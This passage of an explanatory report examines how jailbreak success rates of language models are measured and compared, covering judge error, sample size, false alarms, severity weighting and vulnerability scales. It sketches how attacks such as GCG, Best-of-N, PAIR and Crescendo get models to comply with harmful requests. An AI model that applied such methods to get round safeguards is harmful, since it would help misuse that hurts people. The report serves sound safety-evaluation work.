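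This hardly fits the paper's statement that failure profiles depend on the model. The rates support a simpler description, in which each model has a general level of vulnerability and each group of attacks has a general level of difficulty. The developer does not explain a model's level of vulnerability, since Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed in 4% of conversations overall and its Haiku 4.5 failed in 41%.

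The agreement looks closer than a sample this size should produce. The paper reports a little over 2,500 conversations. If these were spread evenly over 13 models and five groups, each rate in the table would rest on fewer than 40 conversations, and a single failure would change it by more than 2.5 percentage points. Several neighbouring models differ by only one point, so chance should have reversed the order of a few. Either the rates come from many more conversations than the paper reports, or they show less random variation than they should. The large gaps, such as the one between Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, are more credible than the exact order.

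The choice of models also makes agreement more likely, because they range from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from the early days of ChatGPT, to GPT-5.6. When one model fails on 2% of attempts and another on 58%, the second would need a very unusual pattern of weaknesses to do better than the first in any category.

### When is a single ranking fair?

A single ranking is a fair summary when models differ much more in their overall level of weakness than in their patterns of weak points. This is true of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral Large 3, and of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 if the change of attacker doesn't account for the gap. One model is then better in every category, or close enough that only extreme weights would change the order. A ranking can also be fair when models have uneven profiles, as long as they are uneven in the same way. All 13 models in *BLINDSPOT* are weaker when an attacker combines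 tools, and this shared weakness doesn't affect which model is safest.

Even then, the ranking covers only resistance to misuse. Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest failure rate in that test but completed 72% of the legitimate tasks. Llama 3.3 70B completed 97%, and its failure rate was only three points higher.

A single ranking is least informative when two models are nearly tied. In the food-safety study, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small were adjacent at the bottom of the table, with average attack success rates of 50.6% and 49.6%. Reversed text worked on 96% of questions to GPT-4.1 but only 18% of those to Mistral Small, while humour worked on 38% and 94% respectively. Leading models often have similar overall rates, so deployers are most likely to need the full profiles when choosing between them. A profile of an earlier version, or of another model by the same developer, is a poor substitute.

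## Are the measured differences real?

A gap between two attack success rates can come from the test instead of the models. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful when the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison.

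### Different quantities with the same name

The published comparison of 89% with 31% fails the first condition. The higher-scoring attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request as it is and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Its developers collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the judge assessed only that one. The other attack, GCG, adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string over 500 steps. The testers took a single response to the final string. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG could also succeed with any of 392 strings from its 500 steps.

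They also checked how much repetition can achieve without any jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with its replies set to be very random, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that the judge counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a success rate no higher than plain repetition achieves is weak evidence that a complicated jailbreak works.

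Even when two attacks get the same number of tries, which one looks stronger can depend on how many tries they get. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared tree search with Best-of-N, which keeps making small random changes to the text of a request. On Llama 3.1 8B, tree search had the higher success rate after five calls to the model (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%).

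Unequal numbers of tries can also make a model look weaker in one category than in another. Suppose an attacker has four plans for one category and ten for another, as *EvoFlint* did for GPT-4o, and tries each plan once. If every plan has a 10% chance of breaking any behaviour, four plans will break 34% of behaviours and ten will break 65%, although the model is equally weak in both categories.

### Requests that don't measure the category

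The second condition, validity, depends partly on the list of requests. The study that supplied the 160 requests reported success rates above 80% for "political activities" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy at the time. Complying clearly broke the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly acceptable for two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material. The apparent weakness on politics may therefore mostly reflect models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

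Even valid requests can be easier in one category than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a novice's exam on adult content and a graduate exam on hate. They make an exception when the requests in each category match what people send to a deployed model. A higher rate in one category then means that the model fails more often on that kind of request in use, whatever the reason.

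Comparing two models within a category mostly avoids this problem, because unusually easy requests tend to raise every model's rate and so make the whole category look easier.

### How judge errors change a rate

The judge is the other main threat to validity. Let α be the share of replies that are truly harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The flagged replies are the harmful ones it catches plus the harmless ones it gets wrong, so on average

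expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | True rate (α) | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
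| Model B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

For model A, the measured attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The judge makes the same number of mistakes on both models, but most of its mistakes on A are harmful replies it misses, while most on B are harmless replies it flags as harmful. Testing more prompts would only make the false 14-point gap look more certain.

If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both models, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With model A's values, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6. Equal error rates therefore make the models look more alike, but don't reverse their order unless the judge flags harmless replies more often than harmful ones.

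A tester who knows the error rates can undo the distortion by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models in the example. But people have to label a sample of each model's replies to learn the error rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that jailbreak studies rarely report how well the judge does on each model.

False positives matter most for strong models. A model that never gives a harmful reply still has an expected ASR equal to the judge's FPR. If the test counts a goal as reached when the judge flags any of many replies, the error grows with the number of replies. With an FPR of 1% and 100 independent tries per goal, the judge would wrongly flag at least one reply on 63% of goals.

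### A false category profile

The same arithmetic applies to categories. Suppose a model truly fails on 20% of requests about cybercrime and 20% of those about harassment. The judge accepts broken code as real help, so on cybercrime it has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20. It often misses veiled insults, so on harassment the two rates are 0.70 and 0.05. The expected ASRs are

cybercrime: 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 35%

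harassment: 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 18%

The model seems about twice as weak on cybercrime as on harassment, but the whole difference comes from the judge. If a second model truly failed on 50% of requests in both categories, the true 30-point gap between the models would appear as 22.5 points on cybercrime and 19.5 on harassment, which is a small false interaction. Large false interactions require a judge whose errors depend on the combination of model and category.

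Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% and 36%. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in style that left a reply just as harmful could raise a judge's rate of missed harmful replies by up to 0.24. For a model that truly fails half the time, a rise of 0.24 would lower the measured ASR by 12 percentage points.

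### Judges checked against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The labeled replies were from four open-weight models responding to 100 HarmBench requests under five attacks. People rated each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. Partial help therefore counted as harmful, as did unworkable instructions if the model was trying to comply.

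On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the harm category. For requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on the larger Gemma model. This kind of error can make two equally safe models look different.

The coin-flip result understates the judges' accuracy in ordinary use. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over all replies would probably be much higher. The four judges were also fairly small, specialised models, and current frontier models may do better.

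The flagged replies still count as successes in a published ASR. The paper reports the human verdicts inconsistently, but by its counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) harmful. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the researchers allowed for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

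Their correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. For single replies, the result equals TPR × α. The correction removes the false positives but doesn't add back the harmful replies that the judge missed, so the corrected ASR is likely too low.

Using several judges is a less reliable remedy than it sounds, because on some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Franco's requirement that four of five judges agree should reduce false positives, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the judges share. The researchers also offer a set of 41 requests that are easier to judge, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. A test limited to these requests would be narrower and would leave out any category of harm that judges consistently find hard to assess.

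Judge error is unlikely to explain the largest gaps between models. CodeChameleon succeeded on 68% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and 0% of requests to GPT-5.2, with the same requests and the same judge. If the two models had been equally vulnerable, the judge would have had to flag about two thirds of Claude's replies and none of GPT-5.2's, even though the same share of each was harmful. Much less extreme errors could produce a gap of 5 or 10 points.

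### Successes that don't repeat

A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. *The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm, opens with the common complaint that a prompt from an attack with a published success rate of 80% may work in only five of ten attempts. When the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it received ten harmful verdicts in a row, every success rate fell. The rate for PAIR, a search attack, fell from 96% to 80%.

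The drop is better evidence that judges are unreliable than that the target model sometimes refused when asked again. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the judge's verdicts, the drop disappeared in all 11 set-ups. For Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, the ten-verdict rate was 86% with the randomness off and 32% with it turned up.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row lowers the judge's true positive rate as well as its false positive rate. If the judge has a 90% chance of flagging a truly harmful reply in each round, independently, it will flag that reply in all ten rounds only 35% of the time. The rule is also a poor measure of danger when an attacker needs only one success.

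The attacks stayed in the same order under the stricter rule, which lends some support to rankings of attacks. Rankings of models are less certain, because the larger of the two judges lowered the rates more for larger targets, by 20 points for the largest. All five targets were open-weight models with fairly limited safety training, and an evaluation set described in one passage had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict would move the rate by 10 points.

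Testers can't always turn off randomness in the target model. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models, using the setting that should give the same answer every time. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. A single run may therefore be a less dependable guide to one model than to another, even when both come from the same developer.

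### How many prompts does a category need?

Even with a perfect judge, a rate from a small category is imprecise. If a model fails on 10 of 100 requests, another 100 of the same kind might produce 7 failures or 14. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. The Wilson interval works well for rates near 0% or 100%:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

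Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of requests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 failures in 100 requests, the interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that whole safety test sets often have only 100 to 500 prompts. For 75 successes in 150 prompts, their exact method gives a range from 41.7% to 58.3%. Dividing those prompts among ten categories would leave 15 in each.

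A rate of 0% also has a margin of error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so no failures in 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures on *EvoFlint*'s 19 chemical and biological behaviours, but its true rate could be as high as about 15%. To be confident that the rate was below 1%, a deployer would need about 300 requests without a failure.

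Telling two models apart takes more data than measuring one. For the usual standard, which is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of requests needed per model is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing true rates of 10% and 20% takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 requests per model in each category. Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 430. MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark has 24 prompts per category. With one try at each, it could reliably distinguish a model with a true rate of 10% only from one with a rate above 40%.

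Repeating the same requests doesn't fully replace testing new ones. Trying each of 20 requests ten times makes 200 attempts, but if a model almost always fails on some requests and almost never on others, those attempts provide little more information about the category than trying each request once.

Giving both models the same requests does help, because the tester can compare them request by request. GPT-5.4 failed on nine of *EvoFlint*'s 19 chemical and biological behaviours, and Claude failed on none. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of those nine failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and all nine would come from the same model in only one of every 256 tests on average. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is very uncertain.

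### Many categories, many false alarms

A profile also gives the tester many chances to find a difference that isn't there. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable in all ten categories, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of finding a false difference in each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 55 subcategories, as in Franco's study, the chance is 94%, and the tester should expect about three false differences. The most striking difference in a report is quite likely to be one of them.

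The simplest correction divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons. With ten categories, each comparison gets a 0.5% risk, and the number of requests needed to distinguish 10% from 20% rises from about 200 to about 330 per model in each category. Less strict methods limit the share of reported differences that are false, which suits a tester looking for weak points to investigate. A deployer who names one category of interest before seeing the results doesn't need a correction.

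### Pulling small categories towards the average

Testers can get more out of small categories with partial pooling, which combines each category's own rate with the model's overall rate:

estimate = *w* × category rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate

The weight *w* depends on how much the true category rates vary and how much data the category has. If the true rates have variance *τ*² and the category's measured rate has sampling variance *s*², then *w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *s*²).

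Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests overall but on 6 of 20 (30%) in one category. Suppose also that true category rates typically differ from the overall rate by about 5 percentage points. Then *τ*² is 0.0025 and *s*² is about 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20 = 0.0045, so *w* is 0.36 and the estimate is about 17%. If the model had failed on 60 of 200, *w* would be 0.85 and the estimate 27%. A small category therefore needs an extreme failure rate to stand out, which reduces false alarms.

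Partial pooling can hide a real exception. If a developer has protected one domain with a special filter, the other categories are a poor guide to that domain, and pooling would make the model look weaker there than it is. Pooling could also hide a dangerous gap, which would be worse. The method partly guards against both errors because it pulls each estimate less toward the average when the categories clearly differ, as Claude's did in *EvoFlint*. But a test with six or ten categories gives only a rough idea of how much the true rates vary.

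A better version of shrinkage for comparing models pulls each rate towards the rate predicted by the model's general level and the category's general difficulty. This shrinks only the interaction, the gap between the measured and predicted rates, which is what the tester most needs to check. No version corrects a judge's errors, because a consistent mistake looks just like a real difference.

### What gets worse when results are split

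Reporting only the overall rate doesn't avoid these problems. If one model gets more tries than another, or the judge is more lenient towards it, the overall rates are as misleading as the category rates. In the example with two equally weak models, the false gap between 46% and 60% could just as well be between their overall rates.

Errors that differ by category only partly cancel in an average. The model that truly failed on 20% of both cybercrime and harassment requests would have a headline figure of 26.5%, because its measured cybercrime rate is 15 points too high and its harassment rate is only 2 points too low. Poorly chosen requests also distort a category's rate more than the overall rate. The ten political requests make up a sixteenth of that study's list, so they could barely change its overall rate, but they determine its entire result for politics.

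Splitting results into categories always increases sampling error. If a model fails on 100 of 1,000 requests, the confidence interval for its overall failure rate is 8.3% to 12.0%. If the requests are divided equally among ten categories, a category with ten failures has an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%, about three times as wide. Each extra category also adds comparisons, which raises the risk of false alarms, although a table that ranks dozens of models by a single rate has the same problem.

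Using fewer, larger categories would fix both problems. With 1,000 requests per model, a tester could use five categories of 200 and usually distinguish a 10% success rate from a 20% one in any category. Splitting the same requests into 50 categories of 20 would make most of the apparent peaks and dips noise, unless the models differed enormously.

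## Should some failures count for more than others?

An ordinary attack success rate takes no account of how serious each success is, even with a perfect judge and plenty of prompts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 used their creators' own judgement or a language model's, or gave no reason. One researcher classified the benchmarks by hand and another checked the results, and the paper describes the exact counts as indicative.

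### Grave requests and useful replies

Severity can mean how grave the harm would be if someone carried out the request, or how much usable help a particular reply gives. A model can give a worthless answer to a request about a weapon or an excellent answer to a request about shoplifting, so measuring only one kind of severity can be misleading.

*MME-Safety* (2026), a test that combines images and text, measures how serious each request is. GPT-4o rates the intent behind the request from 0 to 10, where 7 or more means lethal or catastrophic consequences. The rating does not depend on how well the attacker disguises the request or what the model replies.

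For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a Microsoft study by Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, then labelled each prompt and reply as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The replies came from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filters off, and 141 of them (11.3%) were harmful to some degree: 95 low, 39 medium and 7 high. A pass-or-fail rate would treat all 141 alike. In 40 cases the reply was more severe than the prompt, and 32 of those prompts were labelled safe. A test that weighted failures only by how severe the prompt was would give those 32 failures no weight, but 29 of them were only low in severity.

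When a reply gives instructions, its severity also depends on whether they would work. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a judge that splits a reply into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks the order of the steps. It rates how well someone could follow the procedure, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully usable answer, and counts anything above 0.25 as a success. They applied it to samples of replies that four public benchmarks had labelled as successes. It rejected 22% to 51% of the sampled replies from three of the benchmarks.

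This judge also makes mistakes. It accepted 42% of 154 replies that models had deliberately made wrong, but five other judging methods accepted 57% to 96%. Wu and colleagues present the judge as an addition to ordinary judging, because a model that tries to help with a weapon and gets the chemistry wrong has still failed to refuse.

### Expected harm

Risk analysts combine severity with frequency. Let *f*_c be the number of requests in harm category *c* over some period, *p*_c the model's failure rate on them, and *s*_c the average harm from one failure. Then

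expected harm = Σ *f*_c × *p*_c × *s*_c

The severity term *s*_c covers both how grave the category is and how often the replies are usable, because the average harm from a failure depends on both. That harm also depends on who gets the reply, so for personal advice, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores how likely the advice is to harm a particular user separately from how bad the harm would be.

Ranking models by expected harm gives the same order as ranking them by a weighted average of their failure rates, with each category's weight proportional to *f*_c × *s*_c. The biosecurity group's tenfold weight for biology in the earlier invented example was a severity weight of this kind. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so a tester doesn't need to measure harm in absolute units.

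### Weighting by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues first add frequency alone:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a record of about a million real exchanges with a chatbot. Two of the four published results don't follow from their inputs:

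| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Published result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

The published figures for the last two rows result from swapping their shares of queries. This error reverses the order of the two largest categories. An appendix to the same paper gives the correct order, with sexual content well ahead.

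In the corrected table, the model's highest failure rate is on violence, at 19.4% of requests, but sexual content produces about six times as many failures because people ask for it more. Across categories, failure rates vary by a factor of about nine and calibrated frequencies by a factor of about 800.

These estimates are rough because they assume that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones, and WildChat's users may not be typical. AIR 2024 also has a middle grade for ambiguous replies, which this formula counts as failures. Yu and colleagues say that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because the adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but adding up the categories can change the overall order.

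Ranking failures by frequency alone also gives strange priorities. Self-harm accounts for only 0.1% of the expected failures in the table. Each self-harm failure would have to be about 800 times as harmful as a sexual content failure for the two categories to matter equally.

Frequency can also reflect a product's popularity instead of the model's safety. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in one suicide-related category is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, even though both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimate assumes that ChatGPT has 59% of the users and Claude 3%. That estimate is useful for a public health agency deciding where to intervene, but a school choosing between the models should use the same frequency for both.

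### A worked estimate in dollars

Yu and colleagues then add severity, using copyright because courts put a price on it. They estimate what GPT-4 Turbo's copyright failures would cost a medium-sized platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day:

| Step | Estimate | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 a day | 3.65 million queries |
| Share using a known jailbreak pattern | 1% | 36,500 jailbreak attempts |
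| Failure rate on HarmBench's copyright requests | 0.6% | 219 infringing replies |
| Share of infringements that lead to a legal claim | 0.2% | 0.44 claims |
| Typical damages | $31,591 | about $14,000 |

They round each factor to a power or half-power of ten and get $10,000, which they present as an illustration. Some of the inputs are rough substitutes. The 1% covers all jailbreaks, because nobody knows what share concerns copyright, and it leaves out people who ask for a protected text without a jailbreak. The 0.2% is the number of new US federal copyright cases in a year (3,944) divided by roughly two million takedown notices.

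The damages figure causes a larger problem because it is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which is close to what a typical case costs. Expected liability requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can make much higher. In this data, awards two standard deviations below and above the logarithmic average are $345 and $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected liability rises from $14,000 to about $180,000 a year.

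Most of this uncertainty disappears when a deployer compares two models on copyright alone. The number of queries, the chance of a claim and the damages are the same for both, so a model with twice the failure rate has twice the expected liability. The uncertainty returns when the deployer weighs copyright against another harm, such as biological weapons, whose damages can't be estimated from court records.

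### How graded schemes set their weights

When a failure has no price, testers usually ask experts how much it should count. In *SceneJailEval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues sort each exchange into one of 14 scenarios, such as violent crime or privacy invasion, and decide whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it is, a language model scores it from 0 to 5 on up to four dimensions: whether the information is correct, how specific it is, how severe the consequences could be and how many people they could affect. The harm score is a weighted sum of these scores.

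Ten experts set the weights separately for each scenario. They first used the Delphi method, in which each expert ranks the dimensions anonymously, sees the group's average and spread, and revises or defends the ranking. The rounds continue until the rankings are close enough. The researchers then turned the rankings into weights with the analytic hierarchy process, which compares the dimensions two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9.

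Suppose severity is three times as important as specificity, and specificity is twice as important as correctness. Then severity must be six times as important as correctness, which gives weights of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Real judgements are rarely this consistent, so the method finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons (the main eigenvector of the matrix of ratios). It also flags sets of judgements that contradict each other too much.

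A weighted sum can give a useless reply a higher harm score than a useful one. A vague and false reply about a mass-casualty weapon would score 5 for severity and 0 on the other two criteria, for a total of 3.3 with these invented weights. A correct, detailed reply about a minor theft would score 1 for severity and 5 on the other two, for a total of 2.3. Multiplying severity by usefulness, as the expected-harm formula in effect does, would give the useless reply a score of zero.

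Grading changed some results. Llama 3 8B failed more often than GPT-4o on false information and defamation (9.0% against 6.7%), but GPT-4o had a slightly higher average harm score. The overall order of the five models stayed the same, apart from a tie between two Llama models.

Some testers get severity scores from language models instead of experts. *CAPSafe* (2026) averages scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 for hazards involving robots and other physical agents. The two models ranked the hazards in nearly the same order, and people agreed with the order given by the averaged scores in 28 of 30 pairs. But agreement about which of two hazards is worse doesn't establish how much worse it is, and expected harm depends on that.

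The spacing between grades can matter more than the grades themselves. If low, medium and high replies in the Microsoft study count as 1, 2 and 3, the seven high replies contribute 11% of the total harm. If the grades count as 1, 10 and 100, the same seven replies contribute 59%. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) uses a scale from 1 for a safe intent to 10 for potential existential harm. If those numbers were used directly as weights, potential existential harm would count only ten times as much as a safe intent.

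### Scales from computer security

Computer security has long had scales for ranking flaws. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw by how an attacker can exploit it and how it affects a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Another, DREAD, averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.

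Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems*, tried these and two similar scales on 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. Three language models scored every attack, and the researchers averaged the scores and checked the reasoning. Most factors barely varied. For example, 55 of the 56 attacks had the same CVSS attack vector, "network", and DREAD damage scores were mostly 7, 8 or 9 out of 10. The researchers conclude that the scales can't separate these attacks well, partly because they were designed around technical damage to systems, whereas a jailbreak changes what a model will write.

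The conclusion is reasonable, but the study probably understates the variation, because averaging three scores reduces it and the researchers mostly looked at variation within each type of attack. Total scores could still differ a good deal. For example, CVSS scores for the eight attacks that poison models or plant backdoors in them ranged from 5.3 to 9.3. A more basic problem is that these scales rate the technique, so a jailbreak would get the same score whether it produced an insult or instructions for a toxin.

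Newer scales measure what the attacker gains. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as modelled on CVSS and drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack and how easy it is to find. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale that also covers capability gains, scope and ease of use.

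A jailbreak's severity on Anthropic's scale can change even if the model doesn't. The company gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. Severity weights therefore need to be dated and regularly revised.

### Who decides the weights?

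The most common objection is that severity weights are value judgements presented as measurements. In *SceneJailEval*, the top severity grade means death or mass casualties for violent crime, extreme vulgarity for sexual content, and breaches of core political and cultural taboos for regionally sensitive issues. Averaging over scenarios treats these as equally bad. Dividing GPT-4o's average harm scores by its success rates gives about 3.9 per successful attack for regionally sensitive issues and 3.4 for weapons of mass destruction. Many people would reject a scale that rates the regional attacks as more harmful, though some governments might defend it.

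People also disagree about individual replies. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did, and argue that a majority vote can hide the views of those most exposed to a harm. Commercial interests can also influence the weights, since a developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to grade them low. The grades can have serious consequences. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

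Leaving out weights is also a judgement, because an unweighted rate treats a weapon and an insult as equally bad, which almost nobody believes. It is better to publish the weights along with each model's rate in every category, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own. Jiang and colleagues describe how their experts chose the weights but don't print them, so readers can't do this with their harm scores.

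### When one category decides everything

Rare catastrophes are harder to deal with. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 requests for harassing messages in a year and ten for help with a pandemic weapon. The model fails on 20% of the harassment requests and 5% of the weapons requests. If each harassing message counts as one unit of harm, harassment adds 20,000 units. If a weapons failure is 100 times as bad, weapons add 50 units, less than 1% of the total. If it is ten million times as bad, weapons add five million units, and harassment is less than 1% of the total.

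With the larger weight, the comparison between models depends almost entirely on the failure rate that is hardest to measure. A model with no failures in 100 weapons requests could still have a true rate of 3%, which would mean three million units of expected harm, or 150 times the total for harassment. The frequency is also a guess and could rise quickly if a working jailbreak became public.

Yu and colleagues also discuss the broader criticism that such calculations miss the complicated interactions between people and technology that cause AI systems to fail. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, and that engineers in those fields use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. This is a good defence of the copyright estimate, but it is weaker for a pandemic, where the severity alone is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

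### Showing how the ranking moves

Expected harm is also a single number, so it can hide the same differences between models as an attack success rate. Testers can reduce this problem by showing how the ranking of models changes as the weights given to different failures vary.

Franco's results for three Anthropic models show how this works. Suppose that child safety and cybersecurity each count *k* times as much as each of the other eight categories. The weighted attack success rates are then:

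| *k* | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 2.7% | 4.6% |

Fable 5 is the safest throughout, so people with very different views of severity can agree on it. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 change places when *k* is about 2.2, so a modest disagreement about severity can reverse their order, even before accounting for the change of attacker between the two tests. A table like this doesn't show which weights are right, but a deployer can use it to see whether the choice of weights would change the ranking.

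### Separate limits for the gravest harms

A tester can also take the most serious categories out of the average and set a maximum failure rate for each. A model that exceeds the limit for biological weapons then fails, however well it does on harassment. The tester doesn't have to decide how many harassment failures are as bad as one biological weapons failure.

Developers already treat some risks separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the Forum's members set capability thresholds for severe risks and add safeguards when a model reaches one. These thresholds apply to what a model can do, so they don't by themselves limit how often an attack may succeed. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard for safeguards and tests only chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

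A maximum failure rate requires separate results for each grave category, which some testers now publish. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports that a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. With a limit of 2%, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass and Gemini 4 Neon would fail. But if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. The limit should therefore specify how many tries the attacker gets.

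Choosing the limit is still a value judgement, and a strict limit takes many requests to check. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a single failure. A model just below the limit also passes while one just above it fails, although the difference between their measured rates may be due to chance. A tester can allow for this by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below the limit, so that a model doesn't pass on too little evidence.

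## What do public leaderboards show and hide?

Current public safety leaderboards differ in which tests they include and how they combine the results into a ranking, so the same model can be among the safest on one and among the most vulnerable on another.

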